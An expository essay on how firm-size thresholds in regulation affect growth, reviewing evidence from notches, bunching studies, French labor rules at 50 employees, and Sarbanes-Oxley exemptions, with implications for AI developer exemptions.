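# How firm-size thresholds in regulation affect growth, and what this implies for exempting smaller AI developers

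## How a size threshold changes what firms do

Many laws apply only to organizations above a certain size. A labor code may require a staff council once a company employs a set number of people, and a tax office may demand fuller accounts above a set turnover. A size threshold is the value at which such a duty begins, and the size measure is the quantity used to set it, such as employees or revenue. Legislators have begun to write artificial intelligence law the same way, placing safety duties, such as publishing a risk plan or reporting dangerous incidents, on the largest developers and exempting the rest. Such an exemption could protect smaller firms that might challenge the leaders, or it could give them a reason to stay small. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from older thresholds in tax, labor and company law, which economists have studied closely.

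AI laws mostly use two measures of size, revenue and training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on data. California's law combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) with one of $500 million in annual revenue.

Lawmakers exempt small firms mainly because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A yearly report that costs $100,000 to prepare takes 10% of the revenue of a firm with $1 million in sales, but 0.01% of the revenue of a firm with $1 billion. Brock and Evans (1985) showed that where compliance has such economies of scale, lighter rules for small firms can sometimes leave some people better off than a uniform rule would, and nobody worse off. The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small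 business* makes a similar argument for tiered rules, but warns that firms may avoid growing to keep the lighter treatment.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. The share was about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, whereas fixed costs alone would put the heaviest load on the smallest. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers attribute the heavier load on mid-sized firms partly to existing exemptions, which shield small firms, and partly to the specialists whom large firms hire to do the work cheaply. A firm challenging the largest ones would probably be mid-sized, so it would have outgrown the exemptions but not yet have the specialists.

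### The arithmetic of a cliff

If a regulation exempts firms below a size threshold and applies in full above it, a firm's total cost jumps when it crosses the threshold. Economists call this a notch. It leaves a firm just above the threshold worse off than one just below it.

Take a firm that earns a profit margin m on each dollar of revenue, and a rule that costs a fixed amount C per year above a revenue threshold R*. At the threshold the firm earns mR*. At some larger revenue R it earns mR − C. Growth past the line therefore leaves the firm worse off whenever mR − C is less than mR*, which rearranges to

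R − R* < C/m.

The sizes that satisfy this condition form the dominated range, and its width is C/m. With a revenue threshold of $10 million, a 10% margin and a compliance cost of $100,000, the width is $1 million. The firm earns $1 million at the threshold and $950,000 at $10.5 million of revenue. Its profit returns to $1 million only when revenue reaches $11 million, so it has no reason to choose a size in between.

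The width of the dominated range depends on the firm's profit margin on additional revenue. Under the same rule, a software company that keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar would face a dominated range of $200,000, while a reseller that keeps two cents would face one of $5 million. A cost that is small relative to revenue can therefore be a serious obstacle to a firm with thin margins.

Some duties cost more as the firm gets bigger. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a share t of all revenue, including the revenue below the threshold. The firm then earns (m − t)R above the threshold, and the dominated range becomes tR*/(m − t). A 1% cost on a $10 million firm is again $100,000 at the threshold, but the range widens to about $1.11 million, because each further dollar of sales now adds nine cents of profit instead of ten. If t is as large as m, no amount of growth makes up the loss.

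Both versions are special cases of a formula from tax research. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied Pakistan's income tax, in which earning slightly more could move a taxpayer into a bracket with a higher rate on all their income. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* gives the width for a cliff with a fixed part and a proportional part, which in the notation used here is (C + tR*)/(m − t).

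Firms may also avoid sizes above the dominated range. A firm that could reach $11.2 million in sales would earn $20,000 more there than at the threshold, but its owners may well decide that $20,000 is too little for the work of making another $1.2 million in sales. Expected future gains have the opposite effect, narrowing the range without eliminating it. Waseem points out that if a larger size today raises future earnings, the upper end of the dominated range is no longer unattractive, since the immediate loss there is close to zero. The lower end stays unattractive because a firm just past the threshold pays the full cost for almost no extra size.

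A kink is milder than a notch. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, describes a notch as a point where the level of what a person or firm can have drops, and a kink as a point where only the slope changes. If the 1% cost applies only to revenue above $10 million, a firm gains less from each extra dollar of revenue above that line than below it, but it always gains something.

| Revenue | Profit with a fixed $100,000 cost above the line | Profit with a 1% cost on all revenue above the line | Profit with a 1% cost only on revenue beyond the line |
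|---|---|---|---|
| $10.0 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10.5 million | $950,000 | $945,000 | $1,045,000 |
| $11.0 million | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $1,090,000 |
| $12.0 million | $1,100,000 | $1,080,000 | $1,180,000 |

Pakistan allowed a direct comparison in 2008, when it let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule with cliffs and a new one with kinks. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found that the cluster of taxpayers below each removed cliff and the gap above it disappeared. The new kinks produced at most small clusters, which they could not distinguish from chance. The contrast is consistent with the arithmetic, though these were employees choosing how much to earn or report, and companies may behave differently.

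### What a firm near the line can do

The simplest response is to stop growing. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, modeled this choice for the French labor rules that apply from 50 employees. In their model, a firm weighs the output it would lose by staying at 49 against a fixed cost plus an added cost per worker. Firms with better managers lose more by staying small, so the best-run firms cross the threshold and a band of somewhat weaker ones stops at 49. Firms that cross may still employ slightly fewer people than they would without the rules, because each worker costs more.

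A firm can also keep growing and misreport its size. This wastes less output than actually limiting growth, but a firm the law was meant to cover then escapes it. Owners can instead outsource part of the work or split the business, turning a company with $12 million in revenue into two with $6 million each. Lawmakers counter splitting with aggregation rules, which count affiliated companies together but don't affect work outsourced to independent contractors.

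A firm can also respond to the threshold by selling itself. The company in the example above, with potential revenue of $10.5 million, does best on its own by stopping at the threshold and earning $1 million. A large buyer that already complies with the rule, and whose compliance bill would not rise, could earn $1,050,000 from the same business. The threshold therefore adds $50,000 a year to the gain from a sale. For firms with more potential, this amount rises until it reaches the full $100,000 compliance cost, so the motive to sell persists beyond the dominated range. If an exemption is meant to keep challengers independent, such sales defeat its purpose, and they could easily go unnoticed in a count of firms on either side of the threshold.

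Finally, many firms cross the line anyway. Some have far more to gain above it than the rule costs them. Others grow through the dominated range too quickly for it to matter. A company that doubles its revenue every year goes from $10 million to $11 million in about seven weeks. And some owners don't notice the line or can't steer precisely enough to stay under it. Kleven and Waseem report that in Pakistan, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed whose incomes fell in a dominated range stayed there, even though they could have had more money for less work. Ignorance seems to be part of the explanation, since people with experience of filing taxes made the mistake less often. Companies with a finance department and a lawyer would presumably make it even less often.

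### How economists measure the response

The usual evidence is bunching, an excess of firms just below a threshold compared with the number expected without it. Miglino and Roma, in *The Costs of Firm Growth*, apply the standard method to Italian firms. They count the firms in narrow size bins to get the observed distribution. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts outside a window around the threshold and extend the curve across the window. This curve is the counterfactual, an estimate of how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold. The surplus of observed firms over the curve just below the threshold is the excess mass, and the shortfall just above it is the missing mass.

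The estimate depends heavily on where the window ends. The lower edge is usually obvious because the pile of firms is sharp. Kleven and Waseem find the upper edge by moving it outward until the number of firms missing from the gap equals the excess number in the pile, assuming that every excess firm came from the gap.

A hypothetical example shows how the number of firms bunched below a threshold can be used to estimate what a rule costs. Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms in every $100,000 step of revenue around a $10 million threshold. The actual count is 60 per step between $10 million and $11 million and matches the curve above that, while 400 surplus firms sit just under the threshold. Sixty percent of the firms in the gap evidently did not react. If all of them had, the surplus would have been 400/0.4 = 1,000 firms, as many as the curve predicts in ten steps. The largest firm willing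 to hold back would therefore have had $11 million in revenue. By staying small, it gives up $1 million of revenue, or $100,000 of profit at a 10% margin, so the rule must cost about that much.

Estimating a rule's cost from bunching also requires the elasticity, meaning how readily firms change their size when the reward for size changes. The same bunching could come from a costly rule and firms that adjust little, or from a cheap rule and firms that adjust readily. Miglino and Roma address this by starting with a rule whose cost they can estimate directly. Italian companies above certain limits must appoint a board of statutory auditors, and official fee schedules indicate roughly what its members earn. The researchers find the elasticity that reconciles those fees with the observed bunching, then use it to estimate the cost of every other rule that uses the same size measure. This relies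 on the strong assumption that a sole trader with €65,000 in revenue responds like a company with €4 million.

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues prove in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that the amount of bunching cannot identify the elasticity unless the researcher restricts in advance how people's underlying preferences vary. A big pile could reflect a strong response, or many people who would have ended up near that point anyway. The smooth curve is one such restriction, and it is usually a plausible assumption. Some piles also have nothing to do with the law, because people like to report round numbers and legislators like to choose them as thresholds. Miglino and Roma check for false alarms by running the same calculation at thousands of points where no rule begins.

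The method also needs data on many firms. Miglino and Roma had revenue and headcount for more than 4.5 million. Only a small number of companies train the largest AI models, too few to fit a smooth curve, so the evidence on bunching for AI has to come by analogy from other industries.

Even a good estimate measures only a regulation's net cost to the firm, because a firm deciding whether to cross a threshold weighs its own costs against its own benefits. The estimate leaves out benefits to others, such as the creditors who gain when Italy's statutory auditors lower the risk that a company defaults. The people who stand to gain from AI safety duties are also mostly outside the firm, so a large cluster of developers just under a threshold would not by itself show that the duty was a bad one.

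A cluster of firms at a threshold also doesn't show whether they are really smaller or only report being smaller. Pakistani companies in the late 2000s paid the higher of two taxes, typically 35% of profit or 0.5% of turnover, with the switch at a profit rate of 1.43%. Waseem found a sharp cluster of companies reporting almost exactly that rate. Moving to the turnover tax barely changed the incentive to produce more but removed the incentive to overstate costs, so most of the cluster must have been evasion. The switch was a kink, so even a kink can produce a large response when firms only have to change their paperwork.

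The largest effects that bunching studies miss may be far from the threshold. From 1973 until a repeal took effect in 2010, Finnish firms with annual depreciation (the yearly write-down on their equipment and buildings) above a fixed amount, €50,500 in later years, paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below it. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) estimates that 18% of the firms that would have crossed the threshold in a given year stayed below it. A firm that holds back its growth starts the next year from a smaller base, and the shortfalls accumulate. While the rule was in force, there were about 18% fewer firms above the threshold than there would otherwise have been, and the shortage extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. A standard bunching study would have treated many of those larger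 firms as unaffected and used them to estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the rule.

The Finnish estimate is more convincing than most because the repeal provided a test. Using only data from 2005 to 2007, the researchers predicted what the distribution would look like without the threshold, and the actual distribution in 2011 to 2013 matched it closely. They also looked for avoidance. Depreciation showed the same pattern in audited accounts as in tax returns, and splitting firms, renting equipment and outsourcing could not explain that pattern, so the missing growth was probably real. They estimated that the threshold had cut employment, capital and value added by about 10% at the firms it affected, including those that had stayed below it because of the rule. A conventional before-and-after comparison of firms on either side of the threshold found almost no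 effect, because its supposedly unaffected group included firms that had limited their growth to stay below the threshold.

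## French labor rules at 50 employees

Discussions of size thresholds often begin with France, where firm counts seem to show companies staying small to avoid regulation. In 2000, far more French manufacturing firms reported 49 employees to the tax authorities than reported 50. Such clusters are rare. Garicano and colleagues note that studies of India, Italy, Portugal and Sri Lanka found slower growth just below the legal threshold but little sign of firms clustering there. Two prominent estimates of what a size threshold costs an economy rely on the French data. When later researchers used payroll records to count the same firms' employees, the cluster at 49 disappeared.

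### The duties and their hidden cost

Between 1995 and 2007, the years that these two estimates cover, a French firm with 50 employees had to do the following:

- set up a works council, an elected staff body that management must consult, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll
- set up a committee on health, safety and working conditions
- appoint a union representative if the workers wanted one
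- share profits with employees under a formal plan
- accept greater liability for workplace accidents
- send the labor ministry detailed monthly reports on all its employment contracts
- bear higher costs when dismissing ten or more workers at once
- carry out a formal professional assessment of every worker over 45

Only the works council's budget is easy to price. Nobody records how many hours managers spend in committee meetings, or what those hours would otherwise have been worth. So Garicano and colleagues tried to infer the total cost of the rules from the sizes firms chose.

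In the model, people differ in managerial ability. A manager of ability α with n employees produces αn^θ, where θ is below 1. Because a manager's attention is limited, each additional employee adds less output than the one before. More able managers run larger firms, and people with little managerial ability do better as employees.

Above 49 employees, the firm pays a fixed amount F, and each worker costs τ times the wage w. This divides people into four groups: employees, managers whose firms would have stayed below 50 anyway, managers who stop at 49, and managers who cross the line and pay. The manager on the border between stopping and crossing earns the same either way:

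α·49^θ − 49w = α·n^θ − τwn − F,

where n is the best size for that manager's firm above the threshold.

The rules also affect firms far from the 50-employee threshold. Larger firms hire fewer people, which pushes wages down. Lower wages help small firms grow, and some people who would have been employees start their own firms. Exempt firms therefore benefit from lower wages as well as from avoiding the cost of compliance.

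To measure the cost, Garicano and colleagues used a regular pattern in firm sizes. In many countries, the number of firms with n employees is roughly proportional to n^−β, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The French rules should create a bulge in this line just below 50 employees and a valley just above, and shift the line down beyond the valley.

The shift shows how large the cost per worker is. A fixed cost alone would create the bulge and the valley, but it would give a firm with 300 employees no reason to employ fewer people. A cost per worker makes every large firm somewhat smaller, so there are fewer firms at each size above the threshold. In the model, the number of firms at each large size is multiplied by τ^−(β−1)/(1−θ). With the estimated β of 1.8 and an assumed θ of 0.8, the exponent is −4. A 2.3% cost per worker (τ = 1.023) then means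 about 9% fewer firms at each large size than if the line through the small firms continued.

That 2.3% is the main estimate, based on 41,067 manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. The shortage of firms just above the threshold ended at about 59 employees. The estimated fixed cost was negative, at −94% of one worker's yearly wage, so the total cost at 50 employees was 50 × 2.3% − 94%, or about a fifth of one yearly wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the fixed cost may be negative because the record-keeping the law requires helps firms run better. The negative fixed cost also made the bulge at 49 employees smaller than a 2.3% cost per worker would produce on its own.

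### From a 2.3% labor cost to 3.4% of GDP

The effect of this cost on the economy depends mostly on whether wages can fall to offset it. If they can, nearly everyone stays employed. In France, a high minimum wage and strong unions limit how far wages can fall, which leads to unemployment in the model.

| Effect of the rules in the model | Wages fully flexible | Wages fall by 70% as much |
|---|---|---|
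| Cost of complying, share of GDP | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Lost output, share of GDP | 0.02% | 2.1% |
| Total loss, share of GDP | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Added unemployment, percentage points | 0 | 2.6 |
| Size of firms above the threshold | −2.5% | −5.2% |
| Profits of small firms | +7.2% | +5.0% |
| Profits of large firms | −1.2% | −3.3% |

Most of the commonly quoted 3.4% loss comes from added unemployment. Garicano and colleagues set wage flexibility at 70% because the rules would then raise unemployment by 2.6 percentage points, the gap in structural unemployment between France and the United States. This in effect attributes the whole gap to the duties at 50 employees, although the two countries' labor markets differ in many other ways. Two other methods, one using a study of the French minimum wage and the other a finance ministry model, gave slightly less flexible wages and losses of 3.7% and 4.0%.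 The estimate of wage flexibility may therefore be about right, but nobody has directly observed the rise in unemployment that the model attributes to the rules.

The 1.3% figure requires less modeling, but it counts all compliance spending as waste. If workers valued the councils and committees, they might accept lower pay at firms that had them. Garicano and colleagues found no drop in wages above 50 employees and concluded that workers place little value on the duties. They acknowledge that this test would not capture benefits to outsiders, such as lower public health spending if safety committees prevent accidents.

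The estimated cost per worker is also sensitive to θ, which the researchers mostly took from other studies. The estimate is 5.9% if θ is 0.5 and 0.7% if θ is 0.9. It also varies by industry, from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport.

### Fewer patents just below the line

A firm that stops growing at 49 employees may also stop looking for new products. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, models firms that grow by inventing, where each successful invention adds a product line and the workers to make it. In the model, the labor rules act as a tax on all of a firm's profit once it has 50 employees. A firm just below the threshold has the least incentive to invent, because a new product would bring in more profit but make the profit on all its products taxable. A firm well above the threshold already pays the tax, so it loses only a small part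 of the profit from each new product.

Patents should therefore become more common as firms get larger, dip just below 50 employees, and then rise again more slowly. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern among 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Firms with 49 employees might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded to rising demand abroad. For example, a French company that already sold cars to China benefited when Chinese demand for cars rose, whatever the company did. Among 20,640 manufacturers that exported, a 10% increase in the size of a firm's market raised its patenting by about 1.1% two years later. Larger firms generally responded more strongly, but the response dropped sharply among firms with 45 to 49 employees.

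The estimate for the whole economy comes from the slope of the relationship between patents and firm size, which was 94.9% as steep above 50 employees as below 45. In the model, this ratio equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η−1)), where τ is now the tax on profit and η measures how quickly research costs rise with the amount of research. With η at 1.5, a value from a study of firms of similar size, the exponent is 2 and the tax is 2.6% of profit. This tax would reduce total innovation by 5.7%, cut annual growth from 1.72% to 1.62%, and make people worse off by the equivalent of at least 2.2% of their consumption.

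These estimates are very uncertain. The difference between the two slopes is smaller than its own standard error, so the data on all firms are consistent with a tax of zero. When Aghion and colleagues simulated this uncertainty, the middle half of the results ranged from a 1.0% to a 10.5% loss of innovation. Raising η from 1.3 to 2 lowers the central estimate from 9.2% to 2.9%. The evidence is firmer for exporting manufacturers, where the slopes and the responses to foreign demand both implied a tax of about 6%, but these firms patent much more than the average French company.

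Only minor inventions seem to suffer. Aghion and colleagues separated the 10% of patents that later patents cited most from the other 90%. The dip below 50 employees was barely visible among the highly cited patents, and firms with 45 to 49 employees showed a weaker response to foreign demand only in the less cited ones. Results were similar when they measured novelty by comparing each patent's text with earlier patents in its field. The likely reason is that a small improvement would take a firm just past the threshold, where the cost outweighs the gain, while a major invention would take it well beyond. A version of the model with both kinds of invention still gives a 5.3% loss of innovation, because minor improvements have value too. But firms with products good enough to displace a market leader would be among the least deterred.

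### Forty-nine employees on paper

Both studies measured firm size by the headcount each firm reported on its tax return. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Les entreprises sous-déclarent-elles leur effectif à 49 salariés pour contourner la loi ?*, compared these numbers with payroll declarations, in which employers list every employee with the dates and hours worked. Employers pay social security contributions based on these lists and risk heavy fines for errors. The 2006 tax returns show a tall peak in the number of firms at 49 employees, but in that year's payroll data the number declines smoothly through 50.

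The discrepancy might come from how the two sources define an employee. Tax returns ask for the average number of people employed at the end of each quarter, while the official payroll statistics convert part-time jobs into full-time equivalents. But when Askenazy and colleagues recalculated the tax-return measure from the payroll records, person by person, the peak was still missing.

They then tested whether firms were deliberately understating their size. Honest mistakes are common, since only 10% to 20% of firms reported exactly the number that their payroll records implied, and about half reported a lower one. But the share underreporting jumped to about 70% at 50 employees, where a lower number begins to benefit the firm.

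The size of the understatement was more revealing. A firm with 50 employees has to leave out one person to report 49, and a firm with 51 has to leave out two. If firms are aiming for 49, the share that understates by exactly one should jump at 50 employees, the share that understates by two should jump at 51, and so on. Askenazy and colleagues found this pattern, and it remained statistically significant for firms with more than 70 employees. Careless bookkeeping would not produce errors of exactly the size needed to report 49.

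Writing 49 on the tax return carried little risk. The number did not affect the firm's tax bill, a false figure brought no tax penalty, and labor inspectors used other definitions of size. Reporting 49 was still useful to the firm because the reported number was often the only public information about its size. Commercial websites republish company accounts, and a union looking for firms without a works council would search those sites. Employees could hardly check the legal headcount themselves. Until 2019 it was a monthly full-time equivalent, and most of the duties began a year after a firm had exceeded the threshold for 12 months out of the previous three years.

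Compliance with the duties tracked the size firms declared, not their payroll count. In data from 2012 to 2016, the share of firms that had a works council, or had at least tried to hold an election for one, rose from about 25% to 60% as declared size passed 49, but barely changed as the payroll count passed 50. Profit-sharing showed the same pattern. Even among firms that declared a size just above the threshold, about four in ten had not tried to elect a council.

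Firms that understated their size don't seem to have also limited their growth. Among firms with 50 to 55 employees on the payroll, Askenazy and colleagues compared those that declared fewer than 50 with those that did not. The understating firms were somewhat smaller and had weaker economic performance, but the size gap did not widen afterwards. This comparison covers only firms that had already reached 50 employees, so it doesn't measure how many others stopped growing before that point.

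### How much of the cost estimates survives

Garicano and colleagues had thought misreporting unlikely to matter much. Employers who lie to the tax or social security authorities risk large fines and prison. In 2009 France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and a worker with a contract and pension rights is hard to hide. These obstacles make it difficult to keep people off the payroll, but the firms that Askenazy and colleagues describe kept everyone on the payroll and understated their headcount in a box that nobody checked.

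Garicano and colleagues also pointed out that investment per worker was unusually high near 50 employees, as if firms were buying machines instead of hiring, and that firms had no reason to falsify their investment. But a false headcount alone distorts this ratio, since a firm with 53 employees that declares 49 appears to invest 8% more per worker than it does. The same error would make firms at 49 look unusually productive, which the researchers also took as support for their model.

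Their best argument is that leaving a few names out of a headcount cannot explain a shortage of firms with 200 employees. When they repeated the analysis with payroll data, the peak at 49 was weaker, but the downward shift beyond the threshold and the estimated cost per worker remained. In a similar reply to Askenazy and colleagues, Aghion and colleagues say they regard every available headcount as an imperfect measure of legal size. Their estimate of the tax compares firms with 10 to 45 employees against firms with 50 to 100, leaving out those just below the threshold.

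The payroll data are still hard to reconcile with the model. If each worker above the threshold cost 2.3% more, firms that would otherwise have employed 50 to 54 people should stop at 49, even if the total cost did not jump at the threshold. The payroll data should then also show a visible cluster of firms at 49. Enough errors in the payroll counts could blur a real cluster, and Aghion and colleagues suggest that this is part of the explanation.

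Deliberate understatement is a better explanation for most of the peak than errors in the payroll records. Such errors could produce the staircase if many firms really had 49 employees and the records overcounted the staff of some by one or two. Those firms would then appear to have 50 or 51 employees and to be understating their size. The works council evidence would fit this account as well, because the declared number would be the accurate one. But payroll errors should also run the other way, so that some firms with 49 employees appeared to have 47 or 48 and to be overstating their size. That would create a second staircase below the threshold, and Askenazy and colleagues found none.

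The downward shift remains, and it does not depend on the peak. Interpreting it as the cost of the law assumes that the line would have been straight from 10 to 1,000 employees without the rules. It also assumes that every firm above 50 bears the cost, which is hard to reconcile with how many of them had no works council. Askenazy and colleagues convert the estimate of 3.4% of GDP to €92 billion a year in 2019 terms and advise caution about estimates that assume full compliance. The French data do not support using that figure as the cost of a size threshold.

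Employees of firms that hid their growth went without the councils and profit shares that the law entitled them to. A government can reduce that loss by checking size against records that firms have good reason to keep accurate, as Askenazy and colleagues recommend.

### A five-year delay

France changed the rules in May 2019 with PACTE, a law on business growth. Since January 2020, a firm counts as having crossed a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it. One full calendar year below the threshold cancels the duties and restarts the count. A firm that had at least 50 employees from 2020 to 2023 and 48 in 2024 would need another five years at or above 50 before the duties applied.

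The five-year delay gives a growing firm time to prepare, and a firm that grows only briefly never faces the duties. But the restart also gives firms a new reason to shrink, since a firm in its fifth year above the line can gain at least five more years of exemption by shrinking just below it for one year. PACTE grouped most thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees and extended the social security headcount to more of the rules. The five-year rule covers some duties, such as profit-sharing, but works councils (now part of a "social and economic committee") and union delegates still depend on a separate headcount in the labor code.

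France Stratégie, a policy analysis body attached to the prime minister's office, led the official evaluation of the law. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) examined firm sizes up to 2022 for this evaluation in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*. In the tax returns for 2018, they counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees and only 537 with 50. None of the four headcounts they took from social security data for the same firms had such a gap. They consider the social security data clearly better because public agencies check it, whereas the headcount on the tax return is optional and missing from a third of returns.

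The gap in the tax returns has been shrinking. In 2017 there were 38 firms with 50 or 51 employees for every 100 with 48 or 49, and by 2022 there were 52. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Owners may worry less about the threshold now that they have five years to adapt, or they may be copying the official headcount that the social security agencies began sending them in 2018. The gap was already smaller in 2018, before PACTE passed, so the official headcount probably explains at least part of the change. If so, firms reported more honestly because they were sent an accurate number, even though their duties hadn't changed.

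### A weaker effect from 30 employees up

The social security data show more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the numbers of smaller and larger firms would predict, a fainter pattern that a graph of the sizes around 50 would not reveal. Mikayelyan and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to firms with 12 to 150 employees, leaving out those with 30 to 70, which the threshold might have affected. From 2015 to 2022, there were on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the line predicted. If all of these firms had grown past the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018.

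Growth rates offer some evidence that French firms grow a little more slowly as they approach 50 employees and recover once they pass it. A firm with 46 employees needs to grow by 9% to reach 50, while one with 36 needs to grow by 11% to reach 40, so firms just below 50 should reach the next multiple of ten more often. But between 2015 and 2018, 39% of firms with 46 to 49 employees did so, compared with 40% of those with 36 to 39. Among firms with 56 to 59 employees, 48% reached 60.

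Owners may start to hesitate long before their firms reach 50 employees. But the estimate of 4,370 firms depends on the straight line fitted to firm sizes, and Mikayelyan and colleagues warn that other economic or institutional causes could bend that line. Fitting a single line to both sides of 50 would also make a permanent drop in the number of firms above 50, like the one Garicano and colleagues estimated, look like an excess below 50. The French data are therefore consistent with a real effect on growth, though the researchers call the effect modest.

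Mikayelyan and colleagues also looked for three ways in which firms might expand without crossing the threshold:

- **Splitting into subsidiaries.** The share of independent firms that belonged to a corporate group three years later rose steadily with size, with no break near 50, perhaps because French courts can count related companies together.
- **Replacing workers with machines.** Capital per worker did not rise unusually fast between 30 and 50 employees, which casts further doubt on the investment pattern in the tax data.
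- **Using trainees, apprentices and subsidized jobs**, which do not count toward the threshold. Firms near 50 used them no more than others did.

The paper lacks the data to test for outsourcing, which may be its most important omission. It cites earlier research that found that French industrial firms used subcontractors to stay below thresholds between 1984 and 2003.

PACTE has made no detectable difference so far. The estimated excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees was 4,552 in 2019, fell to 3,649 in 2020 and had risen to 4,792 by 2022. Firms grew faster after the reform, but at nearly every size, and Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strong post-pandemic job market.

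This test was early, because a firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would not face the delayed duties until 2025, three years after the data end. Any effect by 2022 had to come from owners who knew about the delay and hired more people because of it. The pandemic was also disrupting hiring at the time.

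## Sarbanes-Oxley relief for small public companies

Many size thresholds in US securities law are based on public float, the market value of the shares not held by directors, senior managers or very large shareholders. A French firm decides how many people it employs, but a listed company's float moves with its share price, so a company can cross a threshold just because the stock market rose. It can also get back below a threshold by changing how it finances itself, without shrinking its business.

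### The auditor's report on internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. Section 404 covers internal controls, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. Under Section 404(a), managers assess these controls each year and publish their conclusion. Under Section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must then report on the managers' assessment. Small companies objected most to this second requirement, known as auditor attestation.

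In May 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, gave companies with a float below $75 million extra time to comply with Section 404. Larger companies had to start with fiscal years ending in mid-November 2004 or later. The SEC kept extending the smaller companies' deadline, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the attestation, though not from the managers' assessment. Since 2020, most companies with less than $100 million in revenue have also been exempt if their float is below $700 million.

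The cost of the attestation is uncertain because companies report a single total for audit fees. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies, collects several estimates. In 2019 the agency estimated the cost at $210,000 per company per year. The Government Accountability Office followed 98 companies that lost their exemption and found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year of the change. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated $73,165 a year for companies worth less than $300 million, counting audit fees alone.

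At $210,000 a year, the attestation costs a company with a $75 million float 0.28% of that float each year. If the cost continued forever and investors discounted future costs at 10% a year, it would reduce the company's value by $2.1 million, or 2.8% of the float. For a company with a $2 billion float, the same $2.1 million would be about 0.1% of the float.

The early rules also made it hard for a company to regain small-company status once its float had crossed $75 million. Until December 2005, its float and revenue both had to stay below $25 million for two years in a row. The SEC looked at the float on one day a year, the last business day of the company's second fiscal quarter. A brief jump in the share price could therefore commit a company to years of attestation, so companies approaching the threshold had good reason to keep their float well below it.

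### Ways to hold down the float

Suppose a company has ten million shares trading at $10. Insiders own two million and outsiders own the other eight million, so its float is $80 million. To report $74 million, the company needs its share price to fall to $9.25 or the outsiders' holdings to fall to 7.4 million shares. It could borrow $6 million and buy back 600,000 shares without changing its factories or staff, or insiders could buy those shares. Managers could release bad news shortly before the measurement date and hold good news until afterwards. They could also pass up a profitable investment, which would make the company less valuable and so lower its share price.

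Companies can also stay under the threshold on paper, because they have some discretion over which shareholders count as insiders. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, describes a study by Feng Gao of 716 companies worth between $75 million and $150 million. Those that could expect higher compliance costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders. This resembles French firms reporting 49 employees on their tax returns, except that the definition of an insider is open to legitimate disagreement.

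Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, looked for several of these responses at once. They compared exempt companies with companies that already had to comply and were worth less than $150 million. The second group was a useful benchmark because its companies could hardly leave the regime, so they had little reason to manage their float. The researchers measured the gap between the two groups from June 2003 to December 2005 and subtracted the gap from January 1999 to September 2001, before the act existed. They applied the later rules to sort companies in the earlier period. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the 2003 dividend tax cut, should cancel out.

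In an April 2008 draft, Gao and colleagues estimated the size of each effect from 6,946 yearly observations of companies. After the act, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely than the benchmark group to have a float below $75 million a year later. The researchers also split the exempt companies at a float of $45 million, reasoning that those closer to the $75 million threshold had more reason to try to stay below it.

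| Behavior | Change after the act | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Lower by 3.3% of total assets at larger exempt companies than at smaller ones | Not comparable |
| Buying another company | 2.2 points less likely at smaller exempt companies than in the benchmark group | 9.8% |
| Paying cash to shareholders | 1.9 points more likely at smaller exempt companies, and a further 3.2 points at larger ones | 9.8% |
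| Number of shares held by outsiders | About 4% lower at larger exempt companies than at smaller ones | Not comparable |
| Bad news as a share of good and bad announcements, second quarter | 28.9 points higher at exempt companies | 22.2% |
| Reporting higher earnings than a year before, second quarter | 5.4 points less likely at exempt companies | 50.6% |

The result on bad news is striking, but it comes from only 175 company-quarters, which the researchers coded from headlines. The effects on acquisitions and earnings are only marginally significant, although earnings rebounded in the third quarter, as they would if managers had shifted profit past the measurement date. Exempt companies were no less likely to issue new shares once the researchers controlled for other differences.

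The drop in investment matters most for growth. It appeared at companies with floats of $45 million or more, some of which would have had to grow by two-thirds to reach the threshold. This fits the signs from France that owners may hesitate well before they reach a threshold. But the median float was $24.8 million among exempt companies and $90.9 million in the benchmark group, and the stock market slumped between the two periods. Companies of such different sizes may have recovered at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the law.

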